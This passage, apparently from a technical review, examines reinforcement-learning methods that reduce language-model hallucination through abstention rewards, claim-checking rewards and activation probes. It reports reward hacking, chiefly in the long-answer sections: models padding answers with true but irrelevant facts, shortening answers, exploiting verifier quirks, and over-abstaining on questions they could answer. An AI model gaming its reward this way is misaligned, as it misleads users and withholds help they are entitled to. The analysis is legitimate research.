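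It also declined 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. But a model that had learned to decline all factual questions would have scored just as well, because the set contains no answerable questions and all their answerable tests are in maths. A question with no answer is also a different problem from one whose answer the model does not know. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a follow-up that uses the same maths data to train a 3-billion-parameter model to decline first and then say what information is missing, which at least gives the user something to act on.

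### When answering pays

The scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues can also serve as a training reward, with 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −k for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected reward of p − k(1 − p), which is higher than the reward for abstaining when p > k/(1 + k). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

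The 50% figure also applies within a GRPO group. With a penalty of 1, the mean reward is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by G. An abstention earns 0, so it beats the mean whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones. In a group with one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, the mean is −0.5, so the abstentions gain. Wei and colleagues are therefore not quite right that every group containing a correct answer penalises abstention.

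*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) objects that a single threshold treats easy and hard questions alike. Its method raises the advantage of an abstention when most attempts in the group fail and lowers it when most succeed. In a single training run, it beat the plain three-valued reward on 17 of 31 test sets, about as many as would be expected by chance.

### TruthRL

Wei and colleagues trained several models with the three-valued reward on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions that come with up to 50 web pages each. The training set has only 656 questions, according to Pan and colleagues, who reused it. A language model served as the verifier. The prompt allowed models to answer "I don't know" both before and after training.

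These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG with the web pages supplied. All columns except the last show shares of all questions.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Error rate among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 47% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0.0% | 49% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 26% |

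Compared with the untrained model, TruthRL gives less than half as many wrong answers and more correct ones. But rewarding abstention can't explain the gain in correct answers, because the right-or-wrong reward produces a larger gain. Comparing those two rows isolates the effect of the middle reward. TruthRL abstains more often than the right-or-wrong model by 23.8 percentage points, with 20.1 points fewer wrong answers and 3.7 points fewer correct ones. So about 84% of the extra abstentions replaced wrong answers, compared with only about 40% if the right-or-wrong model had skipped questions at random.

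Without the web pages, TruthRL cut wrong answers from 44.5% to 16.3%, but correct answers fell from 40.1% to 38.7%. Training on a few hundred questions probably taught the model to use documents better and did not add many facts to its memory.

The choice of judge doesn't seem to matter much, since TruthRL's hallucination rate in the table's setting was between 18.2% and 20.2% with judges from three developers. But the training verifier matters a great deal. When Wei and colleagues replaced it with a simple rule-based check, the hallucination rate fell to 3.6%, but the other scores imply that the model gave almost no correct answers. A plausible explanation is that the rule rejected correct answers in unexpected wording. If it recognises only half of the correct answers, a model that is right 60% of the time is rewarded as if it were right 30% of the time, and abstaining becomes the better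 policy.

### R-Tuning, and the cost of a low rate

An older way to teach abstention is to show the model examples of it. *R-Tuning* (2023) introduced fine-tuning on questions sorted by whether the model can already answer them. In the version that Wei and colleagues used as a baseline, the model answers each training question 256 times. If every attempt is wrong, "I don't know" replaces the correct answer as the training target. The main method in *R-Tuning* instead keeps every correct answer as a target and trains the model to express its uncertainty alongside it.

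Across four tests of Qwen2.5 7B without web pages, R-Tuning hallucinates on 11.3% of all questions and TruthRL on 12.9%, but R-Tuning has only about half the accuracy, 9.8% against 18.6%. R-Tuning answers 21% of the questions and gets over half of those wrong, whereas TruthRL answers 31.5% and gets 41% of them wrong. R-Tuning still has the better net score on two of the four tests, because a model that can answer so few questions correctly loses few points by declining to answer.

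The damage is easier to see on grade-school maths, which neither method used for training. Llama 3.1 8B originally solved 83.0% of the problems. After R-Tuning on CRAG it solved 2.4% and declined 91.3%, while after TruthRL it solved 84.6% and declined 2.7%. Declining questions the model could have answered is called over-abstention, and the hallucination rate alone can't reveal it. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) checks for it by dividing the test questions into those the model gets right and those it gets wrong before training, then counting abstentions in each group after training. Some of the correct answers will have been lucky guesses, so a few abstentions in the first group are acceptable, but a large number suggests over-abstention.

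### Changing the reward for abstention

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) fixed the reward at +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward *a* for abstaining. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's probability of being correct is above (1 + *a*)/2. The study used multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option.

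| Reward for abstaining | Break-even | Granite 2B: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen3 4B: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16 |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41 |

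Granite goes from almost never abstaining to abstaining on everything as the reward for abstaining rises from −0.5 to +0.3. Its accuracy is a little under 50%, so the sharpest change comes roughly where abstaining begins to yield more reward than answering an average question. Qwen changes more gradually, but the trade-off is poor. At +0.3, wrong and correct answers have both fallen by 17 points from their levels before training. At 0, the TruthRL setting, Qwen has lost about 10 points of correct answers and removed hardly any errors. Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards reduce errors without severely hurting accuracy, which seems generous. The test set has only about 100 questions, so each figure is also uncertain by up to about 10 points either way.

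On open-ended maths, the untrained Granite model almost never answered "I don't know", and reinforcement learning can't reward a reply that the model doesn't produce. Jha and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned it on a dataset where "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. After reinforcement learning, that version got 35% of questions right and 26% wrong. But a version trained without the fine-tuning step never abstained and got 66% right and 34% wrong, a far better result unless errors are very harmful.

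Changing the reward for abstention is effectively the same as changing the penalty for errors. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so adding the same number to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, has no effect. For example, subtracting 0.5 from rewards of +1 for a correct answer, +0.5 for abstaining and −1 for an error, then doubling the results, gives +1, 0 and −3, which is the reward with an error penalty of 3.

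Wei and colleagues tried abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 on Llama 3.1 8B and chose 0 because it gave the best net score, 37.2 against 34.7 for +0.5. But the net score uses a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, so it favours the model trained with that penalty. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the order reverses. The model trained with +0.5 gets 50.5% right and 15.8% wrong, so it scores about +3, while the standard TruthRL model, trained with 0, scores about −2. The best reward therefore depends on how serious errors are in the intended use.

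### The abstention trap and KARL

Gao and colleagues describe a failure they call the abstention trap. Early in training, most groups that contain an abstention contain only abstentions and wrong answers, so they all push the model towards "I don't know". If the model starts abstaining on every question, all rewards are equal, all advantages are zero and learning stops. Llama 3.1 8B, trained with TruthRL's reward and 64 questions per batch, fell into the trap completely.

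KARL, their alternative, uses each group of answers to estimate whether a question lies within the model's knowledge. If at least one answer is correct, correct answers earn +1, and wrong answers and abstentions both earn −1. If none is correct, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers −1. In the first of two training stages, half of the questions use a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, which gives abstentions no advantage in groups without a correct answer. The second stage uses KARL's reward for all questions.

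On NaturalQuestions without documents, KARL cut Llama's wrong answers from 55.3% to 16.7% of all questions and raised its accuracy from 38.7% to 42.7%. Gao and colleagues' own run of TruthRL had fewer errors, 11.5%, but its accuracy fell to 34.9%. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses k points, KARL scores 42.7 − 16.7k per 100 questions and TruthRL scores 34.9 − 11.5k, so KARL is better only when k is below 1.5. KARL answers 13 more questions per 100 than TruthRL, and on balance about 60% of those extra answers are correct. That is useful if a 60% chance is good enough, but it may only reflect a different trade-off between answering and abstaining. A fairer test would compare KARL with runs at several values of the abstention reward, since the main comparison uses only one.

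The estimate of the knowledge boundary also contributes less to KARL's results than the name suggests. Without the right-or-wrong questions in the first stage, KARL got 36.0% right and 14.0% wrong, close to TruthRL. The estimate is loose, because a question that the model gets right one time in five will produce at least one correct answer in 83% of groups of eight attempts, and KARL then scores abstaining as low as a wrong answer. If the first stage uses only the right-or-wrong reward, the model stops abstaining and the second stage never brings abstention back, for the same reason that Granite could not learn it on maths.

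### Why silence spreads to questions the model can answer

The break-even formula treats each question separately, but a model uses the same weights for all of them. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that training on hard questions can make a model abstain on easy ones. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of questions where answering everything lost points on average, and the model's first word determined whether it answered or abstained. Within ten updates, its typical probability of attempting a question fell from nearly 1 to below 0.01 on a separate set of 500 questions that it could answer. When forced to answer these, it was still right about 95% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge. In a control run that removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the probability of answering stayed near 1.

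The KL penalty, which is meant to keep the model near its starting point, only weakly discourages this. At the weight TruthRL uses, a model that initially answers 88% of questions incurs a penalty of about 0.002 points per question if it stops answering altogether. The penalty's pull back towards answering also weakens as answers become rare, at the same rate as the reward signal. A 7-billion-parameter model did recover after more than 6,000 updates, but this was a single run.

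TruthRL avoided a complete collapse perhaps because Llama, when given web pages, already gained slightly more points than it lost by answering everything, at 48.8% right and 43.5% wrong. In the KARL experiments, which provided no documents, answering everything did not produce a net gain. Che and colleagues designed their mixture so that answering everything would lose points, so their result shows that collapse can happen but is little evidence of how often it would happen in practice.

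They also find that GRPO can cancel the effect of the penalty's size. In a group of seven abstentions and one answer, the answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong. The negative advantage is the same whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the penalty's size. When answers are this rare, the break-even confidence returns to 50%, even if the developer intended 90%.

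*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports a milder version of the problem on grade-school maths, again with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. With a penalty of about 3, the model abstained on 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training, and on 1% of the rest. It was right to abstain more often on the harder problems, but it still attempted most of them. With a penalty about three times as large, it abstained even on problems it had always solved. Its accuracy when answering had risen to between 77% and 80%, below the 90% needed for answering to earn more reward on average than abstaining.

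Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and also produces a confidence estimate. The reward has one part for a correct answer and another that decreases as the squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) grows. After training, the developer sets the threshold for withholding answers. On the same mixture that had led the small model to stop answering, the share of questions it would answer rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A small classifier read the confidence from the model's internal state, so it is unclear whether the method would work if the model stated its confidence in words.

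## Rewarding long answers for claims that check out

A request for a biography has no single correct answer, so the reward for a long answer has to come from checking its claims against evidence. Models have repeatedly learned to raise that reward by saying less or by adding true statements that the user did not ask for.

### Training on preference pairs: FactTune and FLAME

The first methods ran the verifier before training. Katherine Tian and colleagues published FactTune in 2023, and Sheng-Chieh Lin and colleagues published FLAME in 2024. In both, a model writes several answers to each prompt, a verifier such as FActScore rates them, and the ratings determine which answer in each pair the model is trained to prefer. FactTune used prompts from the domains of interest, while FLAME selected fact-seeking prompts from a public set of conversations.

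The training step is direct preference optimization (DPO). For a preferred answer c and a rejected answer r, it minimises

loss = −log σ( β log[π(c)/π₀(c)] − β log[π(r)/π₀(r)] )

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, π₀ is the probability under the original model, β sets how far the two models may diverge, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

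The pairs come from the original model, so they don't cover new mistakes that appear during training. Accurate answers also tend to be shorter, because they leave out the false parts, so DPO can accidentally teach the model to write shorter answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tried to prevent this by pairing only answers whose lengths differed by at most 10%. An initial round of fine-tuning followed by DPO raised Llama 3.1 8B's claim precision from 45.0% to 67.8%, but GPT-4o preferred the new answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time.

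### The Meta reward and its three terms

Chen and colleagues then ran the checker inside the training loop. GRPO trains on answers that the current model has just written, so the reward has to be computed quickly. VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, which they cut to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel on 32 GPUs.

For short factual questions, some reward signals take less computation. Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, reward a sentence according to how often its subject and object appear together in Wikipedia. In their audit of 700 sentences, 24% were correct when the pair never appeared together and 81% when it did so at least 20 times. This frequency is a useful hint about whether a sentence is correct, but much weaker evidence than checking the claim itself.

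If an answer contains T verifiable claims and the search results support F of them, the Meta reward is

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × W

W is 1 if a judge model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ weight the last two terms. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The first term discourages false claims. It is claim precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids division by zero and penalizes extremely short answers, since a single supported claim scores only 0.5. The term does little to encourage detail beyond that, because ten supported claims out of ten score 0.91 and fifty out of fifty score 0.98. Getting fifty claims right is far harder, so training on this term alone creates an incentive to stop early. The second term counters this by rewarding each additional supported claim, each by less than the one before.

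Neither term depends on whether the claims answer the question. In an early experiment, the researchers asked, "Who is Leon Wildes?" The model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. It did not mention that Wildes is famous for fighting John Lennon's deportation from the United States.

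Padding of this kind raises the precision term as well as the detail term. An answer with 15 supported claims out of 20 scores 15/21, or 0.71, on precision. Adding 20 true textbook statements raises the score to 35/41, or 0.85, even though all five errors remain. The third term is meant to prevent this, because a judge should prefer an answer about Wildes to one full of general facts about immigration law.

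Chen and colleagues tested the terms separately. The figures are averages over six benchmarks, and the win rate is the share of comparisons in which the trained model beat the original.

| Reward | λ | μ | Claim precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
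| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model trained on precision and detail does very well on precision and the number of supported claims, but it has the lowest win rate in the table. Chen and colleagues found that it had padded its answers with general statements. The weight on detail was also small, at λ = 0.01, so going from 20 to 40 supported claims adds less than 0.007 to the reward.

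In the headline result, the hallucination rate fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points, from 55.0% of claims to 31.9%. It fell by between 19 and 33 points on each of the six benchmarks. This result comes from the fourth row, where the weight on detail is zero, so the detail term contributed to neither the fall nor the 23% rise in supported claims.

Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the fall in the hallucination rate. The initial fine-tuning, on the most accurate of ten answers to each prompt, had already reduced the rate by 10.9 points, although it also cut supported claims to 17.5. DPO then reached almost the same precision as the final model. The online method's main advantage was in answer quality, with a win rate 16.6 points above DPO's. In the table, 10.9 of those points come from the relevance term.

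Chen and colleagues used VeriScore for both the training reward and the final evaluation, though with different underlying models. They did no human validation, because checking long answers by hand is expensive. The model may therefore have learned some of VeriScore's quirks as well as becoming more accurate.

### Binary RAR: one contradiction and the reward is zero

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, the source of the earlier Qwen3-8B results on PopQA, does away with counting claims. Its reward, Binary RAR (for "retrieval-augmented reward"), works as follows:

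1. Before training, a Google search collects up to ten web pages for each prompt. Prompts with fewer than three pages are dropped.
2. During training, a word-matching search picks the eight passages from those pages that best fit the model's answer.
3. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, reads the answer alongside the passages and looks for contradictions.
4. The reward is 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 if it finds none.

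The verifier is instructed not to count omissions as errors and to pass any claim the passages don't mention. A reply of "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so a model that abstained on every prompt would earn the maximum reward. Short answers are also safer than long ones. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing, an answer with 30 claims passes 21% of the time, and one with 10 passes 60%.

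The KL penalty is what should prevent universal abstention. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original's. For a single prompt, the ideal solution gives each answer y the probability

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(reward(y)/β)

With β = 0.001, passing multiplies an answer's weight by e¹⁰⁰⁰, so failing answers practically disappear. Answers that pass all receive the same factor, so they keep their original proportions. Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, wrongly 38%, and with "I don't know" 2%. Removing the wrong answers leaves 97% correct answers and 3% abstentions. If the original split is 1% correct, 97% wrong, and 2% abstentions, removing the wrong answers leaves two abstentions for every correct answer. The ideal solution therefore abstains mostly on questions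 the original model would have got wrong.

As with TruthRL, however, the penalty is too weak to guarantee this. In the first example, abstaining every time adds about 3.4 to the divergence compared with the ideal solution. With a β of 0.001, that lowers the reward by only about 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. In an ablation, a β of 0.001 produced overly short, uninformative answers, while 0.003 preserved detail. The main run with the 8-billion-parameter model still used 0.001, so the ablation may have used the 4-billion-parameter model, whose main run used 0.003.

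As a second safeguard, the researchers would stop training if the score on any general benchmark fell by more than 10%. The model's general abilities therefore held up partly because the researchers were monitoring those same scores.

### What Binary RAR removed

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The long-form rate is an average over biographies and questions about other real-world entities, many of them obscure. The short-question rate is an average over PopQA and GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers an answer to one from a reference model, with a correction for length.

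| Training | Wrong claims, long answers | Wrong answers, short questions | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| Quality rating from a judge model | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

On biographies, the average number of claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6. Correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, while incorrect claims fell from 21.2 to 5.0. These counts don't measure how important the remaining facts were.

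For long answers, Binary RAR's advantage over the VeriScore reward is small, and on the entity questions the two are nearly equal, at 29.2% and 29.5%. The difference is larger on AlpacaEval, where the VeriScore model lost 12.5 points. But that version of the VeriScore reward appears to lack a relevance term, which Chen and colleagues needed to protect answer quality. The comparison is good evidence against rewarding claim scores alone, but it doesn't test Binary RAR against the full Meta reward.

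Training used ordinary chat prompts, yet the model also learned to abstain on short questions when its instructions allowed it. The share of questions answered wrongly fell from 71.2% to 26.8% on PopQA and from 50.0% to 28.3% on GPQA. (These falls are given in the paper's abstract as 44.4% and 21.7%, which are percentage points; the relative falls are 62% and 43%.) The share answered correctly fell by about 2 points on PopQA and 5 on GPQA. When the instructions required a guess, accuracy was almost the same as before training, so the model had not forgotten the answers.

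Three ablations changed the reward while keeping a factuality check:

- A pass mark of 0.5 on VeriScore made the reward binary, but the model still exploited its sensitivity to style and general quality fell.
- Rewarding the share of claims without a contradiction led to correct but less relevant statements.
- Asking the same verifier for a rating from 0 to 10 led the model to adopt styles that the verifier rated highly.

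A binary score is therefore not enough by itself. The successful version also judges the answer as a whole, so an extra true sentence cannot compensate for a false one. This removes the incentive to pad but leaves an incentive to be brief, which only the KL penalty and the decision to stop training limit.

### Measuring what a strict reward leaves out

In August 2026, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, measured the missing content directly. Their rubrics are checklists of what a good answer to each question should include. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each draft a list, and a third model merges them into at most 25 points, marked as required or optional. If an answer covers some of the required points, its content coverage score is

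coverage = 0.8 × (required points covered / all required points)

Once an answer covers every required point, optional points can raise its score by up to 0.2. An answer made up of thirty true facts about immigration law would score close to zero on a rubric for Leon Wildes.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 4,000 prompts, half of them with documents, and varied only the reward. The strictest reward is 1 if every factual sentence in the answer has support and 0 otherwise. Their adaptation of the Meta reward uses this strict score instead of claim precision and adds terms for detail and relevance. The other versions use either the rubric alone or a weighted average of the rubric score and the strict score.

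Their main results are averages over four tests: questions about supplied documents, LongFact, and biographies with and without the Wikipedia article. The table also gives averages that exclude the closed-book biographies, which the model writes from memory. "Grounded" is the share of answers in which every factual sentence has support.

| Reward | Grounded, four tests | Coverage, four tests | Grounded, three tests | Coverage, three tests |
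|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.214 | 0.459 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Grounding only | 0.412 | 0.334 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Grounding, detail, relevance | 0.308 | 0.418 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Grounding, rubric | 0.258 | 0.480 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| Grounding, rubric, relevance | 0.273 | 0.499 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Rubric only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

With the grounding-only reward, the share of fully grounded answers nearly doubled, from 0.214 to 0.412, but coverage fell from 0.459 to 0.334. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop in coverage to the reward, which penalizes unsupported content but not missing content.

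The closed-book biographies account for about 70% of that fall in coverage, and strict grounding can't explain the fall there. Coverage on them fell from about 0.39 to below 0.05 in every trained version, including the one rewarded only for coverage. On the other three tests, the grounding-only version's coverage fell from 0.58 to 0.48 when Gemini was the judge, but stayed at 0.39 when GPT-OSS was.

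Both judges do agree on the questions about documents, where coverage fell from about 0.60 to 0.43 and answers shrank from more than nine factual sentences to fewer than five. A second model, a Llama 8B that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning, also lost coverage, from 0.364 to either 0.16 or 0.22 (the paper's two tables give different figures). In early runs with this model, answers shortened so abruptly that the researchers added a penalty for very short ones. The strict reward can suppress useful content, but the four-test average exaggerates the effect for Qwen.

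Excluding the closed-book biographies also puts the Meta-style reward's coverage above the untrained model's, which weakens the paper's argument that general reward terms for detail and relevance do little for coverage. The rubric rewards still have the highest coverage, though with some loss of grounding.

Weighting grounding and rubric coverage equally gave the DeepSeek model scores of 0.499 for grounding and 0.457 for coverage. The grounding score is about the same as under the strict reward, and the coverage score is higher than the untrained model's. Grounding can therefore improve without losing content.

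A model can also exploit the rubric by covering every point, whether or not it can do so accurately. With the rubric-only reward, Qwen wrote an average of 36 factual sentences instead of 16, and fewer than one answer in ten was fully grounded.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, had already tried a checklist that should reduce this risk. They sample eight answers from the original model, check the claims against Wikipedia and keep the supported ones, so the checklist contains only facts that the model has stated correctly at least once. A small reward model, trained on supported and refuted claims, scores the truthfulness of everything in the answer, so training requires no searches.

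On LongWiki, a test of long answers about Wikipedia topics, Li and colleagues' truthfulness reward alone raised the precision of Qwen2.5-14B from 0.435 to 0.724 but cut recall from 0.661 to 0.369. Their preferred mixture raised precision to 0.552 and recall to 0.681. Hui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *KuaFu*, address the same problem in a Tencent advertising system by including a completeness bonus in the reward, to keep the system from avoiding errors by withholding information.

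### Are all-or-nothing rewards a mistake?

Binary RAR and the grounding-only reward both score a whole answer as either 1 or 0. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* recommends this design, while Wang and colleagues warn against it. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the two rewards define failure. Binary RAR allows a true sentence that the evidence doesn't mention, but the grounding-only reward counts it as a failure, which gives a model a much stronger incentive to leave material out.

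Binary RAR relies on a KL penalty to keep answers close to their original length, but Wang and colleagues don't list one among their training settings.

The tasks may matter just as much. In the Binary RAR biographies, fewer than a third of the original claims were correct, so the model could delete many of them without losing much correct information. When the prompt includes a document, the model could get most of the relevant facts right, so cutting a sentence is much more likely to remove something useful. Strict rewards are easier to defend when the model would get most claims wrong than when it has good evidence in the prompt. Neither study ran a direct test, which would apply both rewards to the same model with the same KL penalty and measure coverage with the same rubrics.

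### Labelling the reasoning instead

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, question whether reinforcement learning is the best method for this task. They train a model to leave doubtful facts out of its answer, though it can still consider them in its reasoning. For each training prompt, VeriScore checks every step of the model's reasoning, and each step is labelled "reliable" or "unreliable". GPT-5 then rewrites the answer to remove or soften whatever depends on unreliable steps, without adding anything new. Fine-tuning on these examples teaches the model to write the labels itself and answer accordingly.

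Luo and colleagues also re-ran the two earlier rewards. They scored the results with VeriScore's F1, which combines precision with the number of supported claims, and averaged the scores over five benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 61.5 |
| VeriScore reward | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Binary RAR | 65.8 | 68.1 |
| Reliability labels | 69.1 | 71.8 |

Both rewards improved results by about 6.5 points on Llama, but neither made a noticeable difference on Qwen3-8B, even though *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* reports large gains on that model.

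The choice of score doesn't seem to explain the conflict. In the original biography results, precision rose sharply while the number of correct claims hardly changed, so F1 should have risen. But in the re-run, the biography score only went from 39.9 to 40.1. Either the re-run was a much weaker version of the training, or the original gain depends on details of its prompts and evaluation. Until someone resolves this, both the original Qwen figures and any claim that reliability labels beat a well-tuned Binary RAR deserve some caution.

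The full version of the new method also shortens the Qwen3 models' answers by 56% to 63%. F1 limits how much a model can gain by shortening its answers, but it doesn't measure whether the remaining claims are the ones the user needed, so adding a rubric would be useful.

### Rewarding good writing only when the facts hold

*HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines faithfulness to a document and writing quality in one reward. A reward model marks the passages in an answer that the document doesn't support. If it marks none, the answer earns 1 plus a bonus for good writing. Otherwise, the answer loses the bonus and gets a penalty equal to the unsupported share of its text. An answer with one small error therefore earns more than an answer full of errors, which isn't the case under Binary RAR.

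Training Qwen3-4B on faithfulness alone cut its hallucination rate on summaries from 7.3% to 0.7%, but also lowered its creative-writing score from 17.0 to 9.7. Averaging the two rewards gave a hallucination rate of 3.7% and a writing score of 28.8. HARPO gave a hallucination rate of 1.1% and a writing score of 27.5, which both look close to the best of these results.

The conditional bonus may not be the main reason. During training, HARPO also shifts from mostly creative writing to mostly faithfulness tasks. With the same reward but a fixed random mixture of tasks, the hallucination rate was 4.1% and the writing score was 23.7, both slightly worse than with the simple average. The order of the training data therefore seems to matter at least as much as the design of the reward. Yu and colleagues ran each experiment once and used the same model to supply the rewards and judge the hallucination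 rates.

### Errors beyond the verifier's reach

All these methods can discourage only the errors that their verifier detects. Suppose the retrieved passages contradict 80% of false claims about a famous battle but only 10% of false claims about a village school. Under Binary RAR, a false claim in an otherwise clean answer then lowers the expected reward by 0.8 if it is about the battle, but by only 0.1 if it is about the school. Training therefore discourages errors about the battle much more strongly, and the errors that remain may cluster where evidence is scarce.

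VeriScore has the opposite weakness. It discourages obscure made-up claims by treating any claim without evidence as unsupported, but it ignores statements too vague to check. In an example from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, the model trained on VeriScore gives more general and less detailed advice than the Binary RAR model.

The Binary RAR biographies offer some reassurance that the model didn't just replace contradicted claims with inventions that no source mentions. Training punished only contradictions, but the evaluation counted every unsupported claim as wrong, so it would have counted those inventions too. The number of claims marked wrong fell from 21.2 to 5.0. This result covers only people with enough written about them to check, and the evaluation can't detect a shift towards vague language.

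In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem with questions about images. Volunteers had 20 seconds to check each description, and the researchers separated errors that most people caught from those they often missed or needed longer to find. The researchers then trained models with a method related to GRPO that rewarded only correct answers. For one 8-billion-parameter model, the error rate fell from 47% to 19% on the easily checked questions and from 67% to 43% on the hard-to-check questions.

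Training therefore reduced both kinds of error, but it reduced the obvious ones faster. With equal numbers of each kind of question, the hard-to-check questions would account for 69% of the remaining errors, up from 59%. A larger penalty for errors that people tend to miss raised accuracy on those questions by a further 6 to 10 points across three models. These questions were hard to check for people looking at pictures, so the study is only indirect evidence about how text models respond to an automated verifier.

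## Using the model's internal activations as the reward

Chen and colleagues needed 32 GPUs and constant web searches to grade long answers fast enough for training. The model itself may already contain a signal that requires fewer resources. As a model processes text, each layer turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict some property of the text, such as whether a claim is false.

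### What a probe can read

The simplest probe takes the activations h at one token and computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where σ again maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training fits the weights w and the offset b to labelled examples, so that p estimates the probability that the token belongs to a false claim. The language model itself doesn't change.

To create the labels for *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had models write long answers to fact-seeking prompts. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date and citation and marked it as supported or not. Each label covers a whole phrase, although only part of it may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002". The probe therefore learns to give a high score to at least one token in a false phrase and low scores to every token in a true one.

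A common measure of such detectors is AUC, the chance that a random false claim scores higher than a random true one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, the simple probe reached 0.87. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.71. At a threshold where the probe wrongly flagged 10% of the true items, it caught 65% of the false ones. The probe may also miss claims that wrongly connect real people or places, because they contain no invented name or date.

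Obeso and colleagues found that probes on one model also detected false claims in text by other models, with AUCs typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own text. Much of the signal therefore seems to concern the claim itself rather than whether the model that wrote it was guessing, so a good AUC doesn't prove that a model "knows" it is wrong.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test, done at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, wrote 256 attempts to correct or withdraw each false claim that a probe had detected. A single attempt succeeded 17% of the time. Choosing among the 256 with another probe raised this to 34%, while choosing with Gemma's own ratings raised it only to 22%. Gemma's activations evidently held information that its written ratings left out. However,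 the comparison favours the probe, which was trained on hundreds of thousands of graded attempts, while Gemma had no such training as a judge.

Other results are less encouraging. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), the model's output confidence detected hallucinations better than probes did in every model above 410 million parameters. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction corrected none of the errors in seven models. Obeso and colleagues' results partly agree. On short trivia questions, the spread of Llama 3.1 8B's next-token probabilities detected hallucinations with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.92 for the simple probe. Probes' advantage seems clearest in long answers.

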